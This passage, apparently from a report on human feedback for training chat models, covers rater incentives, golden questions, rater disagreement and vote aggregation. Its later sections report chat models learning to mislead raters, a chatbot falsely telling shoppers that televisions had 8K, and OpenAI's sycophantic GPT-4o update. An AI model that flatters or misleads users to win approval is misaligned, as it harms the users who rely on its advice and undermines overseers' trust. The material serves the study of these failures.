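Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how much information each checked item provides about η. For these checks it equals c²/(1 − c²η²), evaluated at the η the developer would choose in the ideal case. If the formulas hold at small n, increasing the number of checked items from 25 to 100 cuts the loss to a quarter of its original value under a linear contract, but only to about 42% under a binary one. No contract can reduce the loss at a faster rate than the linear one.

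The quality of the check matters as much as the number of items. If the ideal η is 0.8, a repeated item provides about 4.5 times as much information as an expert check on a pair that splits 90 to 10, and more than 1,500 times as much when the pair splits 60 to 40.

The loss arises because the raters in the model dislike risk. A careful rater can still lose pay through bad luck in which items are checked, so the developer has to pay extra to compensate for that risk. More checks reduce the role of luck, but under a binary contract, a rater who is nearly certain to get the bonus can save effort by aiming only a little above the threshold, where luck matters again. If raters cared only about their average pay, a linear contract would reach the ideal with any number of checks. But raters seem unlikely to care only about average pay if they worry about paying their bills, as 86% of the workers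 in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey did.

The model's weak point is its assumption that raters who want to save effort choose at random. A rater could instead always pick the answer with more headings. This rater would match their own labels on repeated items 100% of the time, compared with 99% for the careful rater, and would earn the highest bonus under either contract. Dropping inconsistent raters from the data wouldn't remove them either. The developer can detect random clicking with repeated items, but detecting raters who judge by style requires items on which the more stylish answer is wrong.

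### Golden questions

Golden questions are items with a known correct label that a developer mixes into the ordinary work. With 10 of them and a pass mark of 8, a rater who is right 90% of the time passes if they get 8, 9 or 10 right:

P(pass) = 0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349 = 0.930

The table gives the same calculation for other raters, and for a longer test with the same pass mark of 80%.

| Chance of getting each question right | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 40 of 50 |
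|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 99% |
| 70% | 38% | 8% |
| 50% (guessing) | 5% | Under 0.1% |

A ten-question check excludes most guessers, but it passes more than a third of the raters who are wrong 30% of the time. It also fails 7% of the good raters, who may lose a bonus or their job through bad luck.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements for questions used to check raters' work. The answer must be certain, because otherwise a label that doesn't match it may just reflect a different opinion. The questions must also look like the rest of the work, or raters will be careful only on those questions. They recommend using between a few tens and about a hundred questions, since raters can learn to recognise a small set.

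To find these items, they use an existing reward model. It scores both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into P, the probability that the first is better. The certainty of the pair is then:

certainty = 2 × |½ − P|

The reward model's certainty about a pair is zero when it rates both answers equally and close to one when it rates one much higher than the other. The developer picks the pairs with the highest certainty, and experts can then filter the list. Liu and colleagues tested the method on six preference datasets. On most of them, the reward model matched more than 90% of the existing labels in the tenth of pairs with the highest certainty.

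They also tried the questions on 90 raters recruited through Prolific. Each rater judged nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Raters who answered both golden questions correctly got a bonus worth half the base payment. For half the raters, the golden questions looked like ordinary pairs. For the others, the same pairs included a sentence telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys.

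| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs if the rater passed | If the rater failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from poor ones by 11.1 points, compared with 7.0 for the instructions. This is modest evidence, since one pair out of seven is worth 14 points. Raters also had to choose the safer answer, not the more useful one, and the researchers had picked the other seven pairs to have fairly clear answers too. The experiment shows that golden questions can detect inattention, but not that they can detect a rater who reads both answers and prefers the better-looking one.

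A rater who judges only by looks can easily pass. If the better answer also looks better in nine of the ten golden questions, that rater scores nine every time and passes more reliably than the careful rater, who fails 7% of the time.

Choosing the questions with a reward model may make this more likely. A reward model trained to score headings highly will give the highest certainty to pairs in which the answer with better content also has the headings. When the other answer has the headings, the effects of content and style on the scores partly cancel, and the pair gets a low certainty. In the business-plan case, a reward model trained on the 60 to 40 split gives A a probability of 0.6 and the pair a certainty of only 0.2, so the pair won't be selected. If the model weighted style heavily enough to give A a probability of 0.95, the pair might be selected with the wrong answer marked as correct,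 and the raters who did the sum would fail. An expert filter could catch the wrong key, but it couldn't restore pairs that the reward model never selected.

A developer can avoid this problem by writing some golden questions by hand that pair a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one. Three among the ten are enough, because a rater who judges only by style then scores seven and fails. However, these questions are harder for everyone. If careful raters get only 70% of them right, and 90% of the other seven, their pass rate falls from 93% to 80%. The developer would need a longer test or a lower pass mark to avoid rejecting many careful raters.

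### Raters who use a language model

A rater can also save time by asking a language model which answer is better. In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several OpenAI contractors had been fired for using AI to do their work. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which covers the same investigation, adds that some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, and quotes one who said that colleagues use AI "all the time". Mercor, which supplied two of the contractors interviewed, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. These accounts come from a handful of people, so the true rate of AI use is unknown.

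Reviewers who audit other contractors on OpenAI's projects are also told not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable. Reviewers look instead for repetitive phrasing, frequent dashes and work that comes back unusually fast. When a rater submits only a choice between A and B, speed is the only one of these signs they can check, so a rater who copies an AI model's choice and waits a few minutes before submitting it leaves almost no evidence.

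The usual checks also do little to catch contractors who paste in a language model's answers. A capable model will probably do well on golden questions that were easy for a reward model, and it will often give the same verdict when a comparison is repeated. These contractors may therefore appear to be among the best raters on the project.

The resulting label isn't always worse. A current language model can multiply 200 by 30 by 12, and its verdict on the business plan may well be better than that of a person who skims. But a developer who wants model verdicts can collect them openly and more cheaply, and the developer counts pasted verdicts as human. If 30 of 100 raters paste in one model's verdict, the developer records 30 people agreeing when there is only one opinion. This matters most for questions about what people like. International Business Times Australia describes a project in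 which contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and score, among other things, whether the replies are too sycophantic. If they use a chatbot to make that judgement, its answer about how much flattery is acceptable goes back into training as a human opinion.

### Raters who misreport on purpose

Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, said they either chose at random or "purposely" picked the worst output. Suppose careful raters choose B in 90% of cases, which implies a score gap of 2.20. If a tenth of the raters choose at random instead, B's share falls to 86% and the gap to 1.82. If that tenth always does the opposite of what a careful rater would, B's share falls to 82% and the gap to 1.52. Deliberately wrong choices reduce the gap more than random ones, but B remains well ahead in both cases.

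A rater who always picks the worse answer would soon fail a check against experts or golden questions, but would pass one that repeats items, because their choices are perfectly consistent.

Raters who want to steer the model, such as towards a political view or a particular company's products, are harder to catch because they can label everything else honestly. If a tenth of the workforce always votes for A on a pair and the other raters are evenly split, A gets 55% of the labels and a score advantage of 0.20. Under the scaled loss described earlier, the advantage grows to 0.51 if the steering group marks A as "much better" and everyone else marks their choice as "slightly better". Golden questions can't detect this because they need a definite right answer, and steering works best on pairs without one.

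*How Humans Help LLMs*, by Liu and colleagues, describes a model by Hao and Duan (2024) in which raters misreport their preferences to pull the combined result towards their own interests. The developer tries to learn over repeated rounds which rater is the most accurate. This requires later evidence of who was right, which a developer can get for a revenue forecast but not for a question on which people want different things.

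### Whether strain changes what raters prefer

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that long periods of stressful work, or repeated exposure to distressing material, could lead raters to unintentionally favour answers that immediately comfort and validate the user over answers that move on to advice. They call this rater state shift. They offer a plan for testing the hypothesis but say they have no direct evidence of it in preference raters. The strain they cite is documented mainly among content moderators and safety labellers, but some of these workers may also rate chat answers, and some chat prompts are about abuse or self-harm.

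If the effect exists, collecting more labels wouldn't remove it. In one of their illustrations, 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. This shifts the overall preference by 0.20 × 15, or three points, so a pair that would have split 50 to 50 splits 53 to 47 instead, a score gap of about 0.12.

Shared conditions also make a large workforce's labels less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels are about as precise as those of 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured that correlation for preference raters, so this example only illustrates how large the effect could be.

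Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation rises with cumulative exposure to distressing content. Only a developer or its suppliers could test this, because it requires records of what each rater saw and when. Most of the others concern finished models. One is that the validating style will be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and near normal on neutral questions. Outsiders can test these predictions on public models, but a positive result would be weak evidence about raters, since a company might have made its model comforting on purpose.

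Timestamps and rater identities would allow a better test. A developer could check whether preferences drift within a working session or after a run of distressing prompts, while controlling for changes in topic, model and guidelines. Drift could also occur because tired raters start to skim. Skimming should increase the preference for headings and polish on every subject, including business plans, whereas strain, if the hypothesis is right, should increase the preference for validation mainly when the user is in distress.

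## Disagreement between raters and how it is combined

Raters who are rested, well paid and careful still often choose different answers. A developer who collects several labels per pair of answers must decide how to combine conflicting labels. The usual method is a majority vote, which records a narrow split the same way as unanimous agreement. Whether that improves the data depends on why the raters disagreed.

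### How often raters agree

An agreement rate means little unless it is compared with the rate expected from guessing, since two raters who choose between A and B by coin toss agree half the time. Kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both correct for chance agreement and use the same scale.

Developers often publish only the combined label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024, *Diverging Preferences*) obtained and released the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Four raters judged each of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 pairs. The HelpSteer2 votes include those on contested items that NVIDIA had left out of the public version. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales.

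| Dataset | Whose labels | Agreement | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two raters | 73% | About 50% |
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | A researcher and a crowdworker | 63% | About 50% |
| Alpaca-7B answers, 2023 | One rater and the verdict of three others, with half credit for some ties | 62.7% | About 56% |
| MultiPref, 2024 | Raters of the same pair | Weighted kappa 0.27 | 0 |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 | Raters of the same pair, no votes removed | Weighted kappa 0.39 | 0 |
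| HelpSteer3, 2025 | Raters of the same pair, after outlier removal | Weighted kappa 0.89 | 0 |
| US and German toxicity ratings, 2025 | Raters from the same demographic group | Alpha 0.33 to 0.44 | 0 |

The rows up to 2024 cover answers from models that developers have since replaced. The 0.89 for HelpSteer3 was calculated after NVIDIA removed outliers. With the chance correction used in an unweighted kappa, InstructGPT's 73% becomes 0.46 and HH-RLHF's 63% becomes 0.26. Without filtering, raters agree more than they would by chance, but far from completely. Agreement on current models could be even lower if their answers have become more similar in substance, as Prolific believes.

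### Why raters choose different answers

In the business-plan case, the raters split because most of them didn't do the sum. Careful raters can also disagree when two answers are almost equally good and a trivial difference decides the choice, or when a prompt has two reasonable readings. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the model introduces itself as a server. In the other, it shows a command prompt and waits for input.

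Raters may also understand "helpful" differently. They may hold different values: one may want a bereaved user to hear about faith, while another prefers a secular reply. Some have no opinion and answer only because the form requires it.

Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which causes of disagreement are common. They looked for pairs on which raters disagreed about the better answer, leaving out those where every vote was a tie or a slight preference. These made up 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, which is hard to explain by the two answers being nearly equal. The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and assigned causes, often several to one pair.

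| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
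| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Because the causes overlap, the four style figures don't add up to a total for style. They show only that style played a part in between 38% and 82% of the contested pairs in MultiPref, and in at least 44% of those in HelpSteer2. "Style" here also includes complexity, which can affect how useful an answer is, since a simpler explanation may be worth more to a beginner.

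Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not from raters' mistakes. Their evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. They inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers rather than asking the raters. They also assigned causes only to contested pairs, although answers often differ in length even when raters agree. If length differs just as often in the agreed pairs, it explains little about why raters disagreed. Their method would also count a rater who skims and picks the longer answer as someone who prefers detail.

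### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues start from an earlier question, which is whether a label reflects a preference at all. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude comes from a rater who has no real opinion but answers anyway.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording.
- A measurement artefact comes from a failure of the task, such as a rater who misreads the answer or the scale.
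- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling them apart by giving the same rater the same item again later, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers, and checking whether the rater's choices on related items are consistent. Few datasets allow this, because developers seldom show a rater the same item twice. PRISM is an exception, because some of its participants scored the same exchange more than once. The participants, 1,500 people from 75 countries (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Hidden Consensus*), scored answers on a 100-point scale.

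Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which a PRISM rater had scored two very similar items. In 136 of these, or 19.9%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. The two answers were identical in only 65 of the 136, so in the other 71 the rater may have liked one answer better.

The researchers examined 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

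The researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases show that some raters contradict themselves but can't be used to estimate how many labels in PRISM don't reflect an opinion. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of the content. They counted all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might hold about such exchanges.

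*PluriHarms* (2026) is a dataset in which 100 people scored 150 prompts for how harmful it would be to answer them. Three pairs of prompts tested the effect of wording by asking for the same thing in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

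### What happens when inconsistent raters are left out

If inconsistency were random, it would mostly cancel out in a large sample. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it leans in one direction. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores

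The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers then drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that leaving out the less consistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

That figure doesn't match the detailed results in the paper's appendix. The verdict changes on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent raters vote, and on another 11 when only the less consistent raters vote. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The headline figure may therefore combine two different comparisons, unless the analysis left out many of the prompts.

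Variance is also an imperfect measure of reliability, because the prompts within a theme range from mild to severe. A rater who carefully distinguishes between them can have a higher variance than one who scores everything about self-harm near 100. The filter may therefore favour strict raters over reliable ones. If so, the verdicts reversed because the filter changed whose values counted, without improving the data. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

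Age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it in advance. *PluriHarms* found that education and experience of toxic content, combined with the prompt's topic, helped to explain why people disagreed about harm. Background seems to explain some of the differences between people's views, but little of the inconsistency in each person's answers.

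### Prompts with more than one acceptable answer

A forced choice always produces a winner, even if the rater would have been happy with either answer. Chua and colleagues instead gave Malaysian participants prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, with three answers to each, and asked whether each answer was acceptable. Their final data covered 20 people and 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so a dataset that kept only the winner would have lost an answer with majority support.

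The 79% is weak evidence that participants accepted answers for good reasons. They accepted 65% of all answers. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted a given answer 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers accepted by a majority.

The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about expressing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer. Two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against the user's career, and they explained why. On 44 prompts, answers tied for first place, so the tie-breaking rule decided the winner. Answer A won the most prompts, although participants accepted answer B more often overall.

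Forced choices also hide disagreement when all the answers share the same outlook. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose among an ordinary model answer and three answers the researchers had selected to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. People within each country differed widely, yet the English answers of 21 models clustered on the secular, self-expressive side and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

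Each person judged 20 prompts, and only some concerned a given kind of value, so part of the variation between people would appear even if everyone chose at random. Chance is a less likely explanation for the lack of variety among the models. On average, four answers sampled in the usual way included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Prompting one model for diverse values, as the researchers did for Community Alignment, raised this to 60%. Raters who see four secular answers will appear to agree more than they do.

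The resulting dataset has 233,319 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers. With that many votes, a developer can distinguish a 60 to 40 split from a 90 to 10 split, which three raters can't do reliably.

### How a majority vote enlarges the gap

Suppose 60% of people prefer A, and a developer asks five of them about each pair and keeps only the majority's choice. A wins if three, four or five of them choose it:

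P(majority for A) = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% share implies a score gap of 0.41 and a 68% share implies 0.77. The raters' opinions haven't changed, but a reward model trained on many such pairs learns a preference for A that is almost twice as strong. A developer who keeps only unanimous pairs enlarges the gap further. With five raters, the odds of a unanimous A against a unanimous B are (0.6/0.4)⁵, so the gap is five times the original.

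| Share who prefer A | Individual votes | Majority of three | Majority of five | Unanimous five only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 2.03 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.69 | 2.16 | 5.49 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 4.75 | 10.99 |

Zhang and colleagues observed a similar effect in MultiPref. They trained one reward model on majority labels and another on every individual vote. On pairs where raters agreed, the majority-trained model gave its preferred answer an average win probability of 0.79, against 0.67 for the other model. These probabilities correspond to reward gaps of about 1.32 and 0.71. In HelpSteer2 the difference was smaller, at 0.75 against 0.72. The majority-trained models were slightly better at predicting which answer a rater would choose (66.3% against 64.8% in MultiPref), so the harm comes from how strongly they favour the winner.

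Majority voting helps when there is a right answer and most raters find it. If each of five raters is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right 68% of the time. But in the business-plan case, only 40% of raters choose B, and a majority vote among five reduces B's share to 32%.

### Other ways to combine votes

Ali and colleagues tested five methods on the same ratings. They trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on toxicity judgements and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of their outputs. A larger reduction in toxicity is better.

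| Method | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use the first rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only items with full agreement | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement is informative. A simpler explanation for part of the result is the amount of training data. They had 5,475 ratings of 1,761 items, and raters differed at least slightly on about 85% of the items. Keeping every rating therefore gave the models about three times as many examples as keeping only the first rater's, while requiring full agreement left only around 260.

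In the table, averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it reduces each item to a single number and hides disagreement by turning ratings of one and five into a three. This would be expected if several ratings help mainly by cancelling random error. Keeping disagreement may still have advantages, but a toxicity score doesn't measure whether more users got an answer that suited them.

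A reward model can also predict a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. Zhang and colleagues' model predicts a mean and a variance, and is trained to match the raters' votes. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 in two answers' rewards corresponds to a tie, and a difference of more than 1.5 in either direction corresponds to a strong preference.

Two pairs of answers can both have an average difference of zero, even though raters disagree much more about one pair than the other. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.4, about 79% of raters will call the pair a tie. If it is 2, only 20% will, and 45% will strongly prefer one answer or the other. An ordinary reward model gives the two answers in each pair the same score in both cases.

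In practice the gain was modest. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a seriously contested pair as more divisive than an uncontested one, where guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, while the version with means and variances scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. It was about as accurate as the ordinary models at predicting individual votes. A later paper, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), compares majority labels, vote shares and reward distributions on four datasets, including HelpSteer3.

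Personalisation gives different users different rewards. Movva and colleagues learned separate weights for individual Community Alignment raters from a few examples each, which improved predictions of those raters' other choices. Developers can limit the method to chosen traits, so a user who dislikes bullet points could get paragraphs without also getting answers that match their politics. Without that limit, a user who had voted for answers like A would get more reassurance about a plan that loses $78,000 a year.

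Grouping raters is a cruder way to personalise a model. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's, a small difference compared with the 0.084 between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote. Agreement within each sex was low (alpha = 0.38), so most of the disagreement was among raters of the same sex.

### Noise to remove or information to keep

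*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, a 2026 paper, takes the first position. It treats preference data as a mixture of valid and mistaken labels, and estimates that the mistaken share ranges from very small to nearly 50% in public datasets. It argues that a reward model memorises the mistakes and the policy then exploits them. This describes the business-plan case well. But if nearly 50% of a dataset's labels were mistaken, the labels as a whole would be almost as uninformative as coin tosses. When raters split 60 to 40 on a question of taste, a method that assumes one right answer would count 40% of sincere votes as errors.

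*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) discards labels that are logically inconsistent but keeps differences of degree. For example, two raters may both prefer the first answer, while one calls the second "normal" and the other calls it "bad". This approach is sensible, but it leaves open how to handle raters who sincerely prefer opposite answers.

The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether raters choose inconsistently or have stable but different preferences. Suppose a pair splits 60 to 40. If every rater picks A with a probability of 60%, two raters agree 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. If 60% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B, two raters still agree 52% of the time. Having the same people judge the pair again would distinguish the two cases, because they would match their own earlier choice 52% of the time in the first and every time in the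 second. Prolific has not yet run this test on HUMAINE.

A stable choice may still be a poor one, because a rater who always goes by headings is stable too. A developer therefore also needs to change something and see whether the disagreement shrinks. These are the results to expect for each cause:

| Cause | Same rater, same pair, later | What should reduce the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often a different choice, unless the rater goes by style | More time, or showing the rater the correct sum |
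| Nearly equal answers | Often a different choice | A tie option |
| Unclear prompt | Usually the same choice | Finding out what the user meant |
| Different readings of "helpful" | The same choice | A definition in the guideline |
| Different values | The same choice | None of these changes |
| No real opinion | Often a different choice | A "no preference" option |

A developer has a strong reason to preserve disagreement in the final reward only when it comes from different values or settled differences in taste. For most other causes, a better task would produce better labels, and no formula for combining votes can replace it. For example, if the raters who chose A switch to B once they see that the revenue is $72,000, their original votes were mistakes and the developer should discard them. If some still prefer A because they value encouragement, their disagreement reflects a real difference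 in values.

### When style decides a near-tie

Style affects the win rate most when two answers are otherwise equal. If headings add 0.41 to an answer's score, they raise its win rate from 50% to 60% against an equally useful answer, but only from 95% to 97% when it already leads by 3 points on content.

Users lose nothing when raters choose either of two equally useful answers, but a reward model trained on thousands of these near-ties could learn to favor headings even where the plainer answer is better. Suppose five raters label 1,000 near-ties, and each independently chooses the answer with headings 60% of the time. A majority vote would give about 683 labels for headings and 317 against. Keeping only unanimous pairs would leave about 78 for and 10 against. The remaining labels favor headings more strongly, but there are so few that they have much less effect on what the model learns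 about headings overall.

On MultiPref pairs that most raters called a tie, the reward model trained on majority labels still gave the answer it scored higher an average win probability of 0.66, compared with 0.58 for the model trained on every vote. Zhang and colleagues didn't test which features led to the higher scores, so style is only a likely explanation.

Dropping contested pairs would also remove most business-plan cases, because they split 60 to 40 just as near-ties do. To tell the two apart, a developer needs to know how strongly each rater felt. In a true near-tie, nearly everyone marks a tie or a slight preference. In the business-plan case, one rater in five marks B as much better, and the developer should find out why before combining the votes.

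## Immediate approval against later benefit to the user

A rater who doesn't do the arithmetic may never learn what answer A missed, but the user with the business plan will. Her forecast of $720,000 a year averages $60,000 a month. In the first month, her 200 subscribers pay her $6,000 and she spends $12,500. She might have given answer A full marks on the day she read it, but she would be unlikely to a month later.

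Clear guidelines and enough time help raters find faults in the text, but they help much less with judging advice whose value depends on later events. For example, when a user asks for advice about a difficult talk with her sister, even a careful rater can't know how the talk will go.

### What a first reading leaves out

Some errors stay hidden until someone uses the answer. A program may work on the two inputs a rater tries and fail on a third. Some advice cannot be judged right or wrong on paper, because its value depends on how other people react to it. Some effects build up slowly. A student who gets a finished essay from a chat model each week may be pleased every time and learn little over the term.

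A rater has to predict how an answer will turn out for the user, and bases much of that prediction on the answer itself. If the answer is falsely reassuring, the rater will expect too good an outcome and rate the answer too highly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported an early example in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small open models. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten to judge a program. After the models received preference-style training, people accepted 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the models' outputs as correct, but the share that was actually correct barely changed.

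That result is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that much of the finding may come from major bugs. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They question the evidence from this experiment but don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers.

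### Showing raters the outcome first

If the trouble is that raters have to guess the outcome, a developer can show them one before they rate. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this idea, which they call hindsight simulation. They define the user's benefit as the sum of everything that follows from the user's later actions, with distant consequences counting for less:

U = Σ γ^t × r_t

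Here r_t is what the user gains or loses at step t, and γ is a discount factor. An ordinary rating reflects the U that the user expects after reading the answer, so a chat model can raise the rating by making the user more optimistic. A hindsight rating reflects a U calculated from simulated events. If the simulator isn't given the chat model's claims, the model can't raise this rating by exaggerating, only by changing what the user does, which is what a developer wants to reward.

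In the main test, a chatbot advised a shopper who had to choose one of three products or none. The chatbot could see a table with the price and eight features of each product. The shopper couldn't, and had a requirement such as a television with 8K resolution. A larger language model played the shopper, rated the advice and simulated the outcome. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting, then trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the shopper had learned something about the outcome. They scored each purchase by a fixed rule:

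- 0 if the shopper bought nothing
- −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if it did

With immediate ratings, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose throughout training while their true score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot said that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, but none did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and the true score both rose, and the chatbot said that no product met the requirement. The pattern was similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses.

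Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people through Prolific to shop with one chatbot or the other. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the study counted returns as regret.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
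|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, with the spread that Liang and colleagues report, a randomly chosen user of the first chatbot, the worse adviser, would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the second about 51% of the time. After both learned the outcome, the user of the second chatbot would give the higher rating 71% of the time. The gap in Bradley–Terry scores would change from 0.06 in favour of the first chatbot to 0.90 in favour of the second.

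This is good evidence that the timing of a rating can matter a great deal, but the setting suits the method unusually well. Each shopper had one clear requirement, and the table showed whether a product met it. The chatbots were also small models from 2023 and 2024, and language models supplied all the ratings used in training.

The business plan would be harder to simulate because the mistake is already in the user's request, so hiding the chat model's answer from the simulator doesn't remove it. The simulator has to recalculate the figure, because if it used the $720,000, it would show the rater a profitable first year and make answer A look even better in hindsight.

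Outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose one piece of advice works for 70% of users and another for 50%, and a rater sees one independent outcome for each. The better advice succeeds while the worse fails in 35% of cases, and the reverse happens in 15%. A rater who judges by the outcome will therefore choose the worse advice in 30% of the cases where the outcomes differ. A real user experiences only one outcome, but simulating several per answer reduces this error.

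### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

A developer with a large audience can also collect reactions from the people who asked the questions. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two answers. They give implicit feedback when they copy an answer, rephrase a question the model misunderstood, or come back the next day. Most of these signals arrive within minutes.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

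OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and trained it on fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

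An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If w is the weight on thumbs, then:

honest answer's lead = (1 − w) × 1 − w × 1.5

With w at 0.3, the honest answer still leads by 0.25. A second change that lowers its score by 0.3 points would, if made alone, leave it ahead by 0.7. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.05, but a developer who tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

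OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update either. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare the results, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

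The A/B tests couldn't have served as an independent check because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and product use, which reflect much the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had encouraged. The testers at least judged the model by a different standard.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and monitored early use over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases if the model's behaviour raised concerns, even when A/B test results looked good.

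OpenAI's account is unusually candid, but the company was responsible for the problem, wrote the account a week after the event, and called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the weights on its signals or a comparison with and without the thumbs data, so the thumbs signal is only a likely contributor to the flattery, and the size of its effect is unknown.

### Thumbs-up rates in Claude conversations

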